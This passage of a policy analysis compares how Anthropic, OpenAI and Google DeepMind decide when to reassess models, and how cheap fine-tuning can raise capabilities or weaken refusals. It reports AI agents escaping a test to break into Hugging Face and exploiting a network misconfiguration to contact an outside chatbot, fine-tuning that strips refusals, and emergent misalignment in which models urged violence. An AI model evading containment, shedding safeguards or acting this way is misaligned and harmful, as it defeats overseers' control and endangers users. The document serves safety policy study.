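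Anthropic has also changed the baseline. Suppose a Risk Report in January covers model A. In March Anthropic releases the much more capable model B and analyses its risks in the system card, the document of test results that developers often publish with a model. In April it releases model C, which is slightly better than B. Under version 3.0 Anthropic had to compare C with A, so C also needed a discussion. Under version 3.4 it can compare C with B. This avoids repetitive paperwork, but it lets Anthropic move the baseline using a system card, which it describes as held to a lower standard of thoroughness than a Risk Report. Read literally, the text even lets Anthropic add a model to the baseline after analysing only one of the three risks listed.

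Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was competition. Version 2 had committed it to keeping its own models' risks acceptable whatever other developers did. Anthropic argued that if careful companies paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. That argument is about pausing and does not explain why a company should stop using a number to decide when to test. Anthropic gives no separate reason for that change in the changelog.

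A log entry from the same month suggests a reason. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach its threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but wrote that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Once a model is so close to a threshold that the company struggles to tell whether it has reached it, a fourfold step is too coarse for deciding when to reassess.

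Anthropic has also struggled with a numerical threshold elsewhere in the policy. Version 3.4 defines dramatic acceleration partly as double the previous rate of progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic revised that threshold in April and again in July 2026, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. Karnofsky answered that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is accurate, but it also supports the critics, because outsiders have less reason to rely on a criterion that a company can rewrite whenever it becomes inconvenient.

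About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but not the substance of its decisions. The review could therefore show that Anthropic published an analysis on time, but probably not that Anthropic read "significantly" too narrowly when it left out a model. At least 200 employees see the unredacted Risk Reports, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. These employees may be better placed than any auditor to notice if Anthropic interprets "significantly" in its own favor.

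### OpenAI's framework, from a doubling to a plausible chance

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in draft in December 2023, set a lower compute threshold for new tests than the other two companies did. OpenAI planned to test often enough to notice any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it doubles in less than four months.

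The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) no longer calls for a new assessment each time compute doubles. It explains that advances in reasoning now unlock new capabilities with less training than before, so OpenAI can release better models more often. The company therefore wanted tests it could run quickly on each release, with occasional deeper investigations to confirm that the quick tests still work. The reduced need for training is also a good argument against using a compute multiple, because a developer that gains capabilities with little extra training will seldom reach the next doubling.

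OpenAI now applies the framework to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks its existing safeguards report does not address. Its examples include every frontier model planned for outside release, and changes in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing the weights. Incremental updates and distilled models are included only if they show unexpectedly significant increases in capability.

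The condition on updates is hard to apply because a developer can find out that an increase was unexpectedly large only by testing for it. The quick tests reduce this problem if OpenAI runs them on every update. If OpenAI relies only on its expectations to decide which updates to test, it will not test the ones most likely to surprise it.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected that the company had stopped requiring tests of fine-tuned versions and had left this off its published list of changes. This matters to people who modify the company's models, because a developer's tests of fine-tuned versions are often the only evidence of what a customer could do with the model.

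An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards under the framework. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026, sets out how the company meets its legal duties. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI promises a new assessment when something has materially undermined its reasons for accepting the risks, and checks every six months whether its most capable models need an updated report. This follows the *Code of Practice*, except in the exemption for unchanged models. OpenAI's version mentions only capabilities, not tendencies or tools, and requires only that they have not "materially" changed. Under that wording, an update that changed only a model's character, as a 2025 update to GPT-4o did, might not need a new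 report.

The document is also OpenAI's framework under California's SB 53, so it should explain when OpenAI considers a model "substantially modified", but the phrase does not appear in it. The closest passage says that OpenAI "may from time to time" run "light touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model or suspects a material change in risk. This is hardly a criterion, because it does not commit OpenAI to anything in any particular case.

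### Stage reviews and safety cases

After its models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI added a different kind of trigger that autumn. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so a rule that compares new products with old ones would not have covered it, however capable it was.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes such a case harder to build for AI than for aircraft or nuclear plants. The proposal makes training, rather than the finished model, the trigger for assessment, which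 is earlier than in any other policy described here.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides work on a model into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI must review the safety of both the model and its safeguards before moving the model to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop the training or hold back the release.

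The argument for safety changes from one stage to the next:

1. During research, OpenAI trains and tests the model without an internet connection. It relies on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust the model's training to prevent harm.
2. For internal deployment, employees use the model in their daily work, where it can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. Before this stage OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get round safety restrictions, and replays records of real programming sessions to see how it behaves. It also installs the filters against cyber and biological misuse that the public version will have.
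3. Before external deployment, OpenAI runs more safety tests and goes back over the warnings that monitoring raised during staff use. For the most capable models, outside testers take part as well.

A stage review has a practical advantage over the other approaches in this section because nobody has to measure how much more capable a model has become. Developers can easily tell whether employees can use a model outside its isolated environment. The review also happens when an existing safety argument fails, since evidence that a model cannot reach the internet no longer applies once it can.

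The three stages are less helpful for updates. A new version of a released model presumably passes through all of them, but that does not determine how much of the previous version's evidence OpenAI may reuse or how thorough the review of a minor update must be. According to 日本時事新聞, the Safety Advisory Group "may" examine the decisions at each stage, under the board committee's oversight.

Incidents have also led OpenAI to look again at models that had not changed. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a network misconfiguration to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added further barriers.

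### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind initially allowed the largest increase in compute between tests. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, it aimed to test its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. At ninefold growth a year, effective compute takes almost ten months to rise sixfold, so the three-month interval would have triggered most of the tests.

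The company gave up the fixed multiple in 2025. It now uses early warning tests, with alert levels low enough that a model should trigger an alert before it reaches a dangerous capability. In September 2025, the company committed to assessing each new frontier model when it is first released outside the company. Later versions of the model need a further assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

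Alert levels are a sensible replacement for a compute multiple because they measure dangerous abilities directly. But they only work if the company runs the tests, and whether it does depends on how it interprets "meaningful" and "materially". Google's defence of the Gemini 3 Deep Think upgrade showed how much room for interpretation those words leave. A large improvement on abstract puzzles doesn't necessarily mean any gain in biology or hacking, but only tests in those areas could have shown whether there was one.

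The main criteria compare as follows.

| Policy | Measure | Baseline | Time limit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of post-training | Last model to have a comprehensive assessment | About a month, "ideally" | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | "Significantly more capable"; for internal models, significantly greater risk | All models with a public risk analysis | On release; 30 days for internal models; reports every 3–6 months | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the reports |
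| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Plausible chance of reaching a threshold | Existing safeguards report | Before deployment | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Reasons for accepting the risk materially undermined | Last Model Report | Check every six months | OpenAI, with oversight by its Irish company's board |
| OpenAI, stage reviews | Move to the next stage | None needed | Before the move | OpenAI, with oversight by a board committee |
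| Google DeepMind (2025) | Meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | Earlier version of the model | At outside release | Google's internal governance bodies |

### Releases that developers treated as minor

The release of Claude Opus 4.1 is the clearest example of a developer applying a numerical rule. Anthropic released it in August 2025, about two and a half months after Opus 4. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 72.5% to 74.5%. Anthropic concluded that the new version was not "notably more capable". The gain was too small to meet the fourfold condition, and six months had not passed.

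Although Opus 4.1 did not require a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic ran some of its automated tests for dangerous capabilities, tested the model's refusals and behaviour, and published the results in an addendum to the system card. It also kept the stricter safeguards it had adopted for Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the earlier model gave real help with weapons. Underestimating Opus 4.1 would therefore have mattered only if the update had brought the model to the next threshold, and a two-point gain in programming did not suggest that it had. If Anthropic had released the same model in December, the six-month condition would have required a comprehensive assessment.

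OpenAI's decision about GPT-4.1 was more contentious. It released the model to developers on 14 April 2025, the day before it published its revised framework, and did not issue a system card. A spokesperson said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. When OpenAI brought the model to ChatGPT a month later, Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was no more intelligent than o3, which OpenAI had already assessed. By then the company had published GPT-4.1's results on its standard safety tests.

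Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a policy organisation, argued that GPT-4.1's better performance made a safety report more important. OpenAI's comparison with o3 is a reasonable answer to concerns about dangerous abilities, because a model that can do less than an assessed one is unlikely to cross a new threshold. But it provides little evidence about behaviour, since developers train each model separately to refuse requests and follow instructions. The security firm SplxAI ran about 1,000 simulated tests and found that GPT-4.1 strayed from its task and permitted deliberate misuse more often than GPT-4o. Customers replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 needed a comparison of those two models, which o3's results could not provide.

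When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model "clearly exceeding" that model's capabilities. It judged that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold for automating research, which would have required an argument about sabotage risk, but it published the report anyway in February 2026. Unlike version 3.4, the promise named one model as the baseline, which was useful because later releases could not shift it.

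OpenAI changed its assessment of Astra before releasing it. In August 2026, it warned that the model, still in development, might reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its framework. It also disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. After further tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold, the first to do so. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Because OpenAI compared Astra with a fixed description of a dangerous ability, it did not need to decide how much the model differed from its predecessor.

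## Can a cheap modification raise a model's capabilities past a threshold?

Cheap modifications can greatly raise a model's scores, at least on some kinds of task. One group of researchers doubled a model's score on a hard mathematics exam with about $14 of chip time. It is less clear whether cheap training could take a model past a threshold for dangerous abilities. When OpenAI tried to make its open-weight model as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking, the model improved but stayed below the threshold.

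### Gains measured in training compute

It is hard to compare ten extra points on a mathematics test with ten extra points on a test of general knowledge. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Take a model trained with compute C, and a modification that raises its score from p to p\*. Let C′ be the compute that a model of the same family would need to reach p\* without the modification. Then:

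compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

One example is chain-of-thought prompting, which shows a model a few worked solutions so that it reasons step by step. Google trained its PaLM models of 62 billion and 540 billion parameters on the same number of tokens, so the larger one took about nine times the compute. On two sets of mathematics problems, adding the prompt to the smaller model improved results more than switching to the larger model did. The prompt was therefore worth about nine times the training compute on those problems, and it required no training.

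Davidson and colleagues made similar estimates for other techniques:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Teaching a model to browse the web | Over 13 on answering questions | 0.01% | Unchanged |
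| Training a checker to pick the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on mathematics problems | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on general science; over 67 on hard mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Training a model to follow instructions, using human ratings | Over 3,900 on following instructions; none on many language tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |

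Even the most expensive of these used a tenth of the original compute, well below the EU's one-third criterion.

The individual numbers are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on other researchers' published results, which were often meant to show off a new technique. The measure is also unreliable on tasks where extra training compute barely helps, because even a small improvement counts as an enormous gain. One of their formulas equated a combination of techniques with a 1.2-million-fold increase in training compute, and they consider estimates of that kind implausible. They also found smaller gains from chain-of-thought prompting when they used data from more recent models.

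Still, errors of this size would not change the main finding that most of the techniques improved results on at least one test by more than a fivefold increase in compute would. Anthropic's first policy relied on a sixfold buffer in effective compute between a tested model and the dangerous level. A single technique could have used up that buffer in one domain, unless Anthropic's tests already included that technique. Davidson and colleagues therefore advise developers to test with the best techniques available and to treat the result as a lower bound on what the model might do later.

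Developers have since built most of these techniques into their products. A model released today has usually learned to follow instructions, use tools and reason step by step, so an outsider gains little by teaching it those things again. The bigger change came from training models to reason at length before answering. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of general capability has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and the speedup roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. The 2023 survey predates those models.

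### A thousand worked solutions

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to turn an ordinary model into a reasoning model. They gathered 59,000 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning and answer for each. From these they chose 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, on those examples. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips.

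At run time, whenever the model was about to stop reasoning too early, their software also suppressed the stop signal and added the word "Wait". The model then often rechecked its work and corrected a mistake.

The scores below are percentages. AIME is a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, MATH500 has competition problems of mixed difficulty, and GPQA Diamond has doctoral-level science questions.

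| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1, after training | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1, with the run-time trick | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Student of DeepSeek-R1, trained on 800,000 examples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

Most of the improvement came from the training and a smaller part from the trick. The largest gain was on AIME, where the model went from 8 correct answers to 17, but that exam has only 30 questions. The gain of about ten points on GPQA was measured on 198 questions and is better evidence that the model had improved beyond mathematics.

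The fine-tuning took about seven chip-hours, which would cost $14 at $2 an hour. If the chips ran at half their peak speed, that is about 1.2×10^19 FLOP. The original training would have taken about 1.9×10^23 FLOP even if Qwen's developers had used only one trillion tokens, which is very few for a modern model of this size. The fine-tuning would then be less than 0.01% of the original compute. Muennighoff and colleagues would have had to do over 5,000 times as much training to reach one third of the original compute.

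The $14 excludes the researchers' time, the 59,000 solutions that Gemini wrote and any failed attempts. The result also depended heavily on the choice of examples. When the researchers picked 1,000 at random, or took only the most varied or those with the longest reasoning, the model's AIME score was around 30% lower on average than with their final selection of 1,000. Training on all 59,000 brought no substantial further gain over that selection. A count of training operations would not reflect how well the examples were chosen.

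As teacher models improve, the same small amount of fine-tuning can also produce a stronger student. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a later version, s1.1, which replaced Gemini's solutions with ones written by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight reasoning model. Muennighoff and colleagues call s1.1 better than the original.

DeepSeek's own student model, also with 32 billion parameters, was trained on 800 times as many examples as s1. If training time rose in proportion to the number of examples, it took about 5,500 chip-hours and cost about $11,000. The model scored within eight points of its teacher on AIME but was further behind on GPQA.

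Distillation needs a teacher that is better than the student, so, as Davidson and colleagues point out, it cannot improve the most capable models. But a capability threshold applies to a model's abilities whether or not another model already has them. Suppose a developer keeps a dangerous model behind filters, and somebody trains a small open-weight model on enough of its answers. The small model could cross a threshold that its teacher had already crossed, and it would have none of the filters.

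### Larger runs of reinforcement learning

Muennighoff and colleagues chose the cheapest approach they could find. The leading reasoning models of that period were trained with reinforcement learning, which costs much more. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek used it to make R1 from its earlier V3 model. Muennighoff and colleagues say this took millions of samples and several stages of training.

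The amount of compute used in this stage has grown quickly. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts V3's full training at 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for China, at a cost of about $5.6 million. Post-training took only 5,000 of those hours, or 0.2%. The Chinese developer MiniMax ran reinforcement learning on its M1 model for three weeks using 512 of the same chips. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), this took about 258,000 chip-hours and cost $530,000. That is about 50 times the chip-hours DeepSeek used for all of V3's post-training.

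If a downstream modifier did as much reinforcement learning on V3 as MiniMax did on M1, it would use about 9% as many chip-hours as V3's original training. Doing this three times would still use less than a third. The share would probably be even lower if measured in operations, because chips spend much of reinforcement learning generating answers, and they perform fewer operations per hour doing that than in ordinary training.

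Measurements that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 give some idea of how much capability this stage can add. Pretraining loss shows how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, and lower is better. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets these losses beside scores on a general capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
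| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either but scored well below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with smaller differences. They were almost equally good at predicting text, but oaoage gives their scores as 130, 133 and 140.

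Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts models on a single scale of capability, which makes it possible to roughly convert the gap between GPT-4o and o3 into compute. The paper models capability as C = k log F + b, where C is capability, F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o3 scores 2.51, a difference of 0.74. With the paper's average k of 0.168, the compute-equivalent gain is e^(0.74 ÷ 0.168), or about 80. It is about 40 with the paper's highest value of k and about 480 with the lowest.

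This shows that post-training can add a lot of general capability, but not that it can do so cheaply. OpenAI has not published how much compute o3's reinforcement learning took, and two models with the same loss may differ in other ways. If a modifier had to use as much compute for reinforcement learning as the original developer used for pre-training, the modification would easily meet the one-third criterion. The published costs of V3 and M1 suggest that useful runs can be much smaller.

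### OpenAI's test on biology and hacking

Methods that raise mathematics scores matter for a safety argument only if they also raise dangerous abilities. OpenAI tested this before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and perhaps millions of dollars for computing, but lacked the means to train such a model from scratch.

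The researchers first trained away the model's refusals. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and general ability held up. They then used further reinforcement learning to make the model as capable as they could in biology, with access to a web browser, and in hacking, with exercises in a simulated environment.

They compared the results with those of OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below "High", the level in its framework at which stronger safeguards apply. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

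The fine-tuned model improved substantially on many biology tests, partly because it had stopped refusing. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. On four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had trained it for that task. It was worse than o3 at hacking. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached High in either area.

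This is fairly strong evidence about that model at that time. The researchers used OpenAI's own training tools, which were better than those most attackers would have. They also report that two cheaper methods, supervised fine-tuning and scaffolding, did little for the model's hacking ability. Letting the model answer many times and taking the most common answer did not help on the biology tests they tried.

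The gpt-oss result is weaker evidence about other models. Gpt-oss had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning, and Wallace and colleagues did not expect more of it to improve general ability dramatically. A model released with less post-training might have more left to gain. The margin was also uncomfortable, because OpenAI was by then treating another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. A model that starts just below a threshold needs only a small gain from modification to cross it. Anyone who downloaded gpt-oss can also apply training methods that did not exist in 2025.

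The legal tests can also give different results for an attacker with the assumed budget. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 2.1 million H100-hours for gpt-oss's training, which would cost about $4.2 million at $2 an hour. The EU's one-third criterion would then be about $1.4 million, so an attacker who spent $1 million would stay below it and one who spent $2 million would exceed it. Both would fall far short of SB 1047's $10 million threshold, which is more than twice the cost of the model's original training. SB 1047 would not have covered gpt-oss anyway, because the model cost far too little to train.

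### Whether cheap training adds ability or draws it out

A thousand examples seem too few to teach a model much mathematics. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which describes the same s1 experiment, concludes that the ability to reason was latent in the pretrained weights. On this view, fine-tuning taught the model to use what it had learned in pretraining.

If that is right, pre-training limits what cheap modifications can achieve. That would help developers who rely on an inability argument, because they could estimate the limit by fine-tuning the model themselves before release. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss followed this reasoning.

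A developer can find a latent ability only with a method that brings it out. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved 8 of the 30 AIME questions. Muennighoff and colleagues also had it answer each question up to 64 times and took the most common answer, but it still scored below s1, the fine-tuned version. A tester who used only that method would have badly underestimated the model, because someone who later learned about s1 could have made the same weights far more capable with half an hour of fine-tuning.

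Whether a modification draws out an existing ability or adds a new one therefore matters less for the risk than for when to reassess. If the ability was latent, the important event is the discovery of the technique that draws it out, which affects every model people can apply it to. A rule that requires reassessment only after a large modification to one model would not cover that discovery.

The gains from cheap training are also often narrow. With its run-time technique, s1 scored 56.7% on AIME, compared with 44.6% for OpenAI's o1-preview, but on GPQA it scored only 59.6%, compared with 73.3% for o1-preview. In the 2023 survey, the model trained to use tools got no better at translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. A higher score on one test may be weak evidence that a model can plan and carry out a whole attack, which requires many different skills.

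That is reassuring about general-purpose systems that could do many kinds of harm, but less so about capability thresholds, because developers define many of them for a single field. A modification that improved only a model's virology skills could push it past a biological threshold without changing its other scores. Williams and colleagues note that a company can also raise the risk unintentionally if it improves a model for a legitimate purpose and the same skill is useful to an attacker.

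### Better methods with the same compute

As training methods improve, a fixed compute threshold covers fewer and fewer dangerous models. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI estimated that training methods improve sixfold a year. It first compared models within three of Meta's Llama families, each trained by one method at several sizes, and found that capability rose 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural log of compute. It then found that the leading models improved by 0.297 units a year after allowing for their compute. The estimate is therefore e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

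Results differ widely across the three families, ranging overall from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement. The estimate also leaves out distilled models, whose abilities depend partly on the compute used for the teacher model.

At the central rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 1.7×10^25 in a year, and less than 10^25 after about 15 months. At the fastest rate in the range, the compute needed would fall below 10^25 FLOP in seven months.

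Anthropic's disclosures in December 2026 suggest that this is happening. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took considerably less. It also reports that Sam McCandlish, another of the company's founders, argued that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone can miss capable models, and that the Hugging Face incident fell outside the rules because of it.

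Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. IT之家 reports that McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible, since it would bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation. But at the central rate of progress, a tenfold cut would offset only those 15 months of progress.

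*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that the figures include reinforcement learning, so the simplest objection to them, that they leave it out, doesn't hold. In a reply on the same page, the commenter Vladimir_Nesov notes that the word "most" in the disclosure means Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26. The most capable model at any given time may therefore still need a very large training run.

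Many algorithmic improvements work well only in large training runs. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with a hypothetical architecture that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. A small company could not get the full benefit of such a method by training its own model, but it could get much of it by fine-tuning a model that a larger developer had trained that way.

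Those starting models may now be improving faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. If open-weight developers make similar progress, a modifier will need to add less capability to push a model past any fixed threshold.

Better training methods also weaken a threshold that depends on the original compute, such as the EU's. A company might train a two-year-old model further, using just under a third of the original compute. If methods have improved sixfold each year, each new operation is worth 36 old ones, so the company has added about 12 times the original training in effective compute. The actual gain would be smaller, because some improvements work only when a developer trains a model from the beginning. But the company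 could still change the model far more than one would expect from a third of the original compute, and the EU's criterion would be least strict for the oldest models.

### What compute and cost triggers would catch

The table below compares the modifications discussed here with the two tests. All costs assume $2 per chip-hour. The figures in the second and third rows come from scaling up or transferring a published run, and those in the last two come from dividing the attacker's assumed budget by the chip-hour price.

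| Modification | Chip-hours | Cost | Share of original training | Over one third? | Over $10 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1's fine-tuning | 7 | $14 | Under 0.01% | No | No |
| The same, with 800 times as many examples | 5,500 | $11,000 | About 5% at most | No | No |
| Reinforcement learning on V3, on the scale of M1's | 258,000 | $520,000 | 9% | No | No |
| An attacker with $1 million fine-tunes gpt-oss | 500,000 | $1 million | 24% | No | No |
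| An attacker with $9 million fine-tunes gpt-oss | 4.5 million | $9 million | 214% | Yes | No |

Lowering the EU's threshold from a third to 5% would help with the larger runs. It would cover both attackers and the reinforcement learning on V3. The burden would be small because few companies use that much compute to modify a model. A large reinforcement learning run is also a good reason to expect new general abilities.

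No compute threshold would work for the smallest modifications. If the hospital-software company fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with six passes over its 10 million tokens of clinical notes, it would use about as much compute as Muennighoff and colleagues used to train s1. The company's fine-tuning would teach the model the style of a hospital record, while the s1 training doubled the model's score on a mathematics exam. A compute threshold low enough to catch s1 would also catch thousands of harmless projects, and a threshold based on price would work no better.

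Regulators can therefore use compute to find some modifications that need a new assessment, but low compute does not show that a modification is safe. To judge modifications that use little compute, they would need to know what the training data taught the model or see test results from the relevant field. If nobody will run those tests, the original developer's worst-case fine-tuning has to cover these modifications, with enough margin for undiscovered techniques. If the weights are public, that margin has to last as long as people use the model.

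## Can a small update make a model less safe without making it more capable?

Yes, a small update can weaken a model's refusals or change how it tends to behave while its scores on capability tests stay the same. Triggers for a new safety assessment that are based on compute or capability miss such changes, because neither measure reflects them.

Suppose a model knows enough to help someone make a biological weapon but refuses 99 in 100 such requests. An update then lowers the refusal rate to 80 in 100. Attackers now get help 20 times as often, though the model knows no more biology than before. A test of dangerous abilities may not detect the change, because careful developers run such tests on versions without safety training so that refusals do not affect the result. A safety argument that relied on the model's refusals would no longer hold.

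### Refusals weakened by ordinary fine-tuning

People can often remove a model's safeguards cheaply, but safeguards can also weaken unintentionally. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets could degrade a model's safety training, though less than harmful data did. When the paper appeared, OpenAI customers could fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Meta had released the weights of its Llama models.

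Those models are long out of date, so the size of the effect in 2023 is a poor guide to its size in current models. The existence of the effect is better supported. A 2025 paper on fine-tuning and evaluation consistency, mentioned earlier, also found a loss of safety. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier work and notes that small amounts of benign data can be enough to make a model less safe, even with a LoRA add-on.

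The hospital-software company could easily miss such a loss, because it would check whether its model summarises clinical notes correctly, not whether the model still refuses to explain how to poison someone.

### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

A model that has lost its refusals still mostly does what users ask. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow task starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, even when users aren't trying to elicit them. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing security flaws. According to Domingues and colleagues, the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and advocated wiping out humanity.

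If each of those exchanges were 500 tokens long, the dataset would total 3 million tokens, less than a third the size of the hospital-software company's clinical notes. For a model originally trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, one pass over that data would use about a millionth of the original compute.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI and added controls. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and wrote three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set and asked the fine-tuned models 44 unrelated questions. Only the models trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting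 when asked for quick ways to make money.

Training on subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than training on obviously wrong ones. This is a problem for anyone who relies on inspecting training data, because reviewers are likely to miss subtle errors. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so safety training wearing off cannot fully explain it.

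Other researchers have reported very different rates:

- Llama-3.3-70B went from no misaligned answers to 40.7% after fine-tuning on risky financial data, according to *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026).
- Qwen2.5-14B reached 27.7% in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).
- *Position* (2026), a critique of research in this area, cites 4.01% for fine-tuning on misaligned code, and under 10% for some Llama and Gemma models trained on an extreme-sports dataset.

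These figures can't be used to rank the models because the training data, and often the test questions, differed. The same answers can also produce a different rate if the judge or cutoff changes. And a model can look misaligned when fine-tuning has only made it worse at answering.

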